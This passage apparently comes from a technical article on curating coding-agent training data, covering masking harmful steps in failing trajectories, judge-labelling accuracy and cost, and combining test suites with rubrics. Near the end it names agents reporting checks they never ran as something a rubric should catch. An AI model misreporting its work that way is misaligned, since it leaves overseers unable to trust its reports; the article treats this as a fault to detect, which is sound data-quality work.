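| The same, with harmful steps masked in the failing trajectories | 32.2% |
| The same, with harmful steps masked in all trajectories | 29.4% |

Without masking, adding the failing trajectories hurt performance, but with masking it raised the score by 1.3 points over passing trajectories alone (95% interval 0.4 to 2.3). Masking the passing trajectories with the same labels appears to have hurt performance (last row), perhaps because many of the masked steps were useful.

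The labels were quite inaccurate. On 444 hand-labelled steps, the judge flagged only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. Labelling the 5,000 failing trajectories cost $660, or about 13 cents each. This can still be worth the money when most trajectories fail, as they did in the original pool, because each trajectory has already cost much more to produce.

### Choosing a check

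Tests alone are a reasonable filter if the task is fully defined by how the program should behave and the suite accepts different correct solutions. A trainer can check whether the suite does this by running it on a few correct patches with different designs. If the suite rejects any of them, it is too narrow to be a hard gate, but the trainer can still give the results to a judge as evidence, as in *sudo L7*.

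A rubric has to be the only filter when there is nothing to run, or when the data isn't valuable enough to justify setting up an environment. The *Agentic Rubrics* results suggest that rubrics can outperform model-written tests, especially if the rubric writer can explore the files.

Most programming tasks with a sound test suite call for both methods, with the tests rejecting candidates that fail and a rubric choosing among those that pass. Researchers have tried adding a second signal to tests in three settings, and the combination worked better than tests alone in all three. Raghavendra and colleagues used a rubric to select answers at inference time, and ByteDance used one in fine-tuning. *SWE-RM* instead used a trained scorer without written criteria in reinforcement learning.

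How much a rubric adds to unit tests depends on the two making different errors, so a rubric that only checks whether the program works would add little. The criteria should cover what the tests don't, such as whether the patch duplicates an existing feature or whether the agent reported checks it never ran.

The same division works for tasks without a conventional test suite, such as the reconciliation memo, with scripts in place of the tests. If a script fails a correct memo because the total is in a different cell, the trainer should fix the script before using it to reject anything.
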